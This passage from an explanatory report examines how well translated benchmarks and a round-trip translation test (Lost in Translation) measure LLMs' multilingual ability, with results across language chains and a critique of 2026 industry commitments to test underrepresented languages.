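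Among these six, mathematics scores no longer agreed with users' votes. The rank correlation with LMArena was −0.09 for MT-AIME24, a set of translated competition problems, and −0.26 for INCLUDE. Both multilingual tests instead correlated strongly with English tests of the same skill. MT-AIME24 correlated at 0.94 with AIME25, a newer set of competition problems in English, and INCLUDE at 0.83 with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Thinking versions scored more than 20 points higher on MT-AIME24, but users did not prefer them.

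The group sorted the errors of Qwen3-235B's thinking version in 11 languages by cause. In French, Russian and Thai, every error on MT-AIME24 came from faulty reasoning rather than misreading the question. In Bengali and Chinese, over 96% of the errors on INCLUDE came from missing knowledge. The models also wrote nearly all their reasoning in English, which fits Beibitkhan's suggestion that asking strong models to work through English adds little.

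Skorobogat and colleagues conclude that such tests don't measure multilingual ability. That is fair for ranking strong models in French or Thai, but it doesn't hold for Mongolian. On MiLiC-Eval, Llama-3.1-8B solved most of the mathematics problems in English but few of the same problems in Mongolian, so poor mathematical ability can't explain the gap. A translated mathematics test is therefore more useful for comparing one model's performance across languages than for comparing several models in one language.

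### Translating a text there and back

As an alternative, the group built a test called Lost in Translation (LiT), in which a model translates an English text into another language and back. A judge, Grok 4.1 Fast, compares the result with the original. The judge needs to read only English, and nobody has to write a reference translation.

The judge deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, such as an invented statement. A text passes if it scores at least 80 out of 100, so it can pass with up to four major errors but fails with a single critical one. Across seven languages, the share of passing texts had a rank correlation of 0.94 with users' votes.

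That figure sounds more precise than it is. The formula for a rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two neighbouring models out of six swap places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/210, or 0.94. One more swap elsewhere would lower it to 0.89. Only six of the 720 possible orders match the votes this well, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the six models are really three pairs of close relatives. The group acknowledges the small number and treats the correlations as a contrast between kinds of test rather than as proof on their own.

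The full test is much harder. It translates 200 texts through eight chains, each of which passes through four languages before returning to English. The African chain runs through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and the South American chain runs through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. The table gives the percentage of texts that passed.

| Model | High-resource chains | Medium-resource chains | African chain | South American chain |
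|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0 | 94.7 | 78.5 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, thinking | 89.5 | 82.0 | 41.0 | 15.0 |
| GLM-5, thinking | 89.8 | 80.0 | 30.5 | 7.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.0 | 81.3 | 60.0 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 81.3 | 57.7 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Gemini leads by a wide margin in small languages, as it does on CMiLBench. But the chains exaggerate how badly the other models do in each language, because errors accumulate over five translations. If a model kept the meaning of 80% of texts at each step, and errors at different steps were independent, only 33% (0.8⁵) would keep their meaning through all five. The result also doesn't show which step lost the meaning, and a model might handle Swahili well and fail only in Amharic.

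Round-trip translation can also hide the wrong-script problem that MiLiC-Eval found in Kazakh. A model that writes Cyrillic instead of Arabic letters may still translate its own output back into perfect English, so the text passes. The same could happen if a model wrote Kyrgyz instead of Kazakh or left hard words in English.

Skorobogat and colleagues recognise that awkward or unsuitable wording can disappear when a translation is translated back into the original language. They therefore tested 60 sentences with idioms, ambiguous words and shifts in tone, and the models ranked much as before. This shows that the ranking is stable, but speakers would have to read a sample of the intermediate translations to establish whether they are good.

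No one has validated the round-trip method in a minority language. The votes cover Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish, and they validate only single round trips, not chains. A similar check for Tibetan or Uyghur would need thousands of LMArena votes from speakers of those languages, and LMArena's current users may not be typical speakers even of the large languages. It would be more practical to ask a few dozen speakers to compare answers from five or six models and see whether their ranking matches the one from round trips.

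### Public promises to test more languages

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, AI companies signed the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The signatories include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and four Indian developers, according to Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, writes that the two commitments are to publish anonymized data on how people use the companies' systems and to strengthen testing in underrepresented languages and cultural contexts.

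The commitment to strengthen testing is so vague that a company could claim to have met it by adding one translated exam in one more language. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) call the commitment a massive step forward but warn that it could become a box-checking exercise. They want independent researchers to run tests too, companies to publish their results regularly, and tests to suit the place where people use a system. A health test translated from English may include little about tuberculosis, which is far more common in India than in most Western countries.

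In September 2026, the Gates Foundation announced a broader coalition of 60 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and the OpenAI Foundation. Their joint statement, *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, aims for 3.4 billion people whose languages are underrepresented in AI to be able to use it in their own language and voice within five years. The partners plan to work on open language data, benchmarks, usable tools and safe deployment.

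The statement doesn't require signatories to test any particular language or publish scores, and it doesn't define how well a system must work before people count as able to use it. The coalition will settle its governance over the coming year, according to the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026). The coalition may become more demanding than the New Delhi agreement, because a secretariat will track what each signatory has promised (Pollard, *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*, 2026).

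Neither initiative is likely to do much for the languages in MiLiC-Eval soon. No Chinese developer is on the Gates Foundation's list or among the New Delhi signatories that Telecom Live names, so the companies behind Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM have promised nothing under either initiative. The coalition's target is also a number of people, 3.4 billion, which favours widely spoken languages. MiLiC-Eval's four languages have only about 1% as many speakers, so the coalition could come very close to its target without improving AI in any of them.
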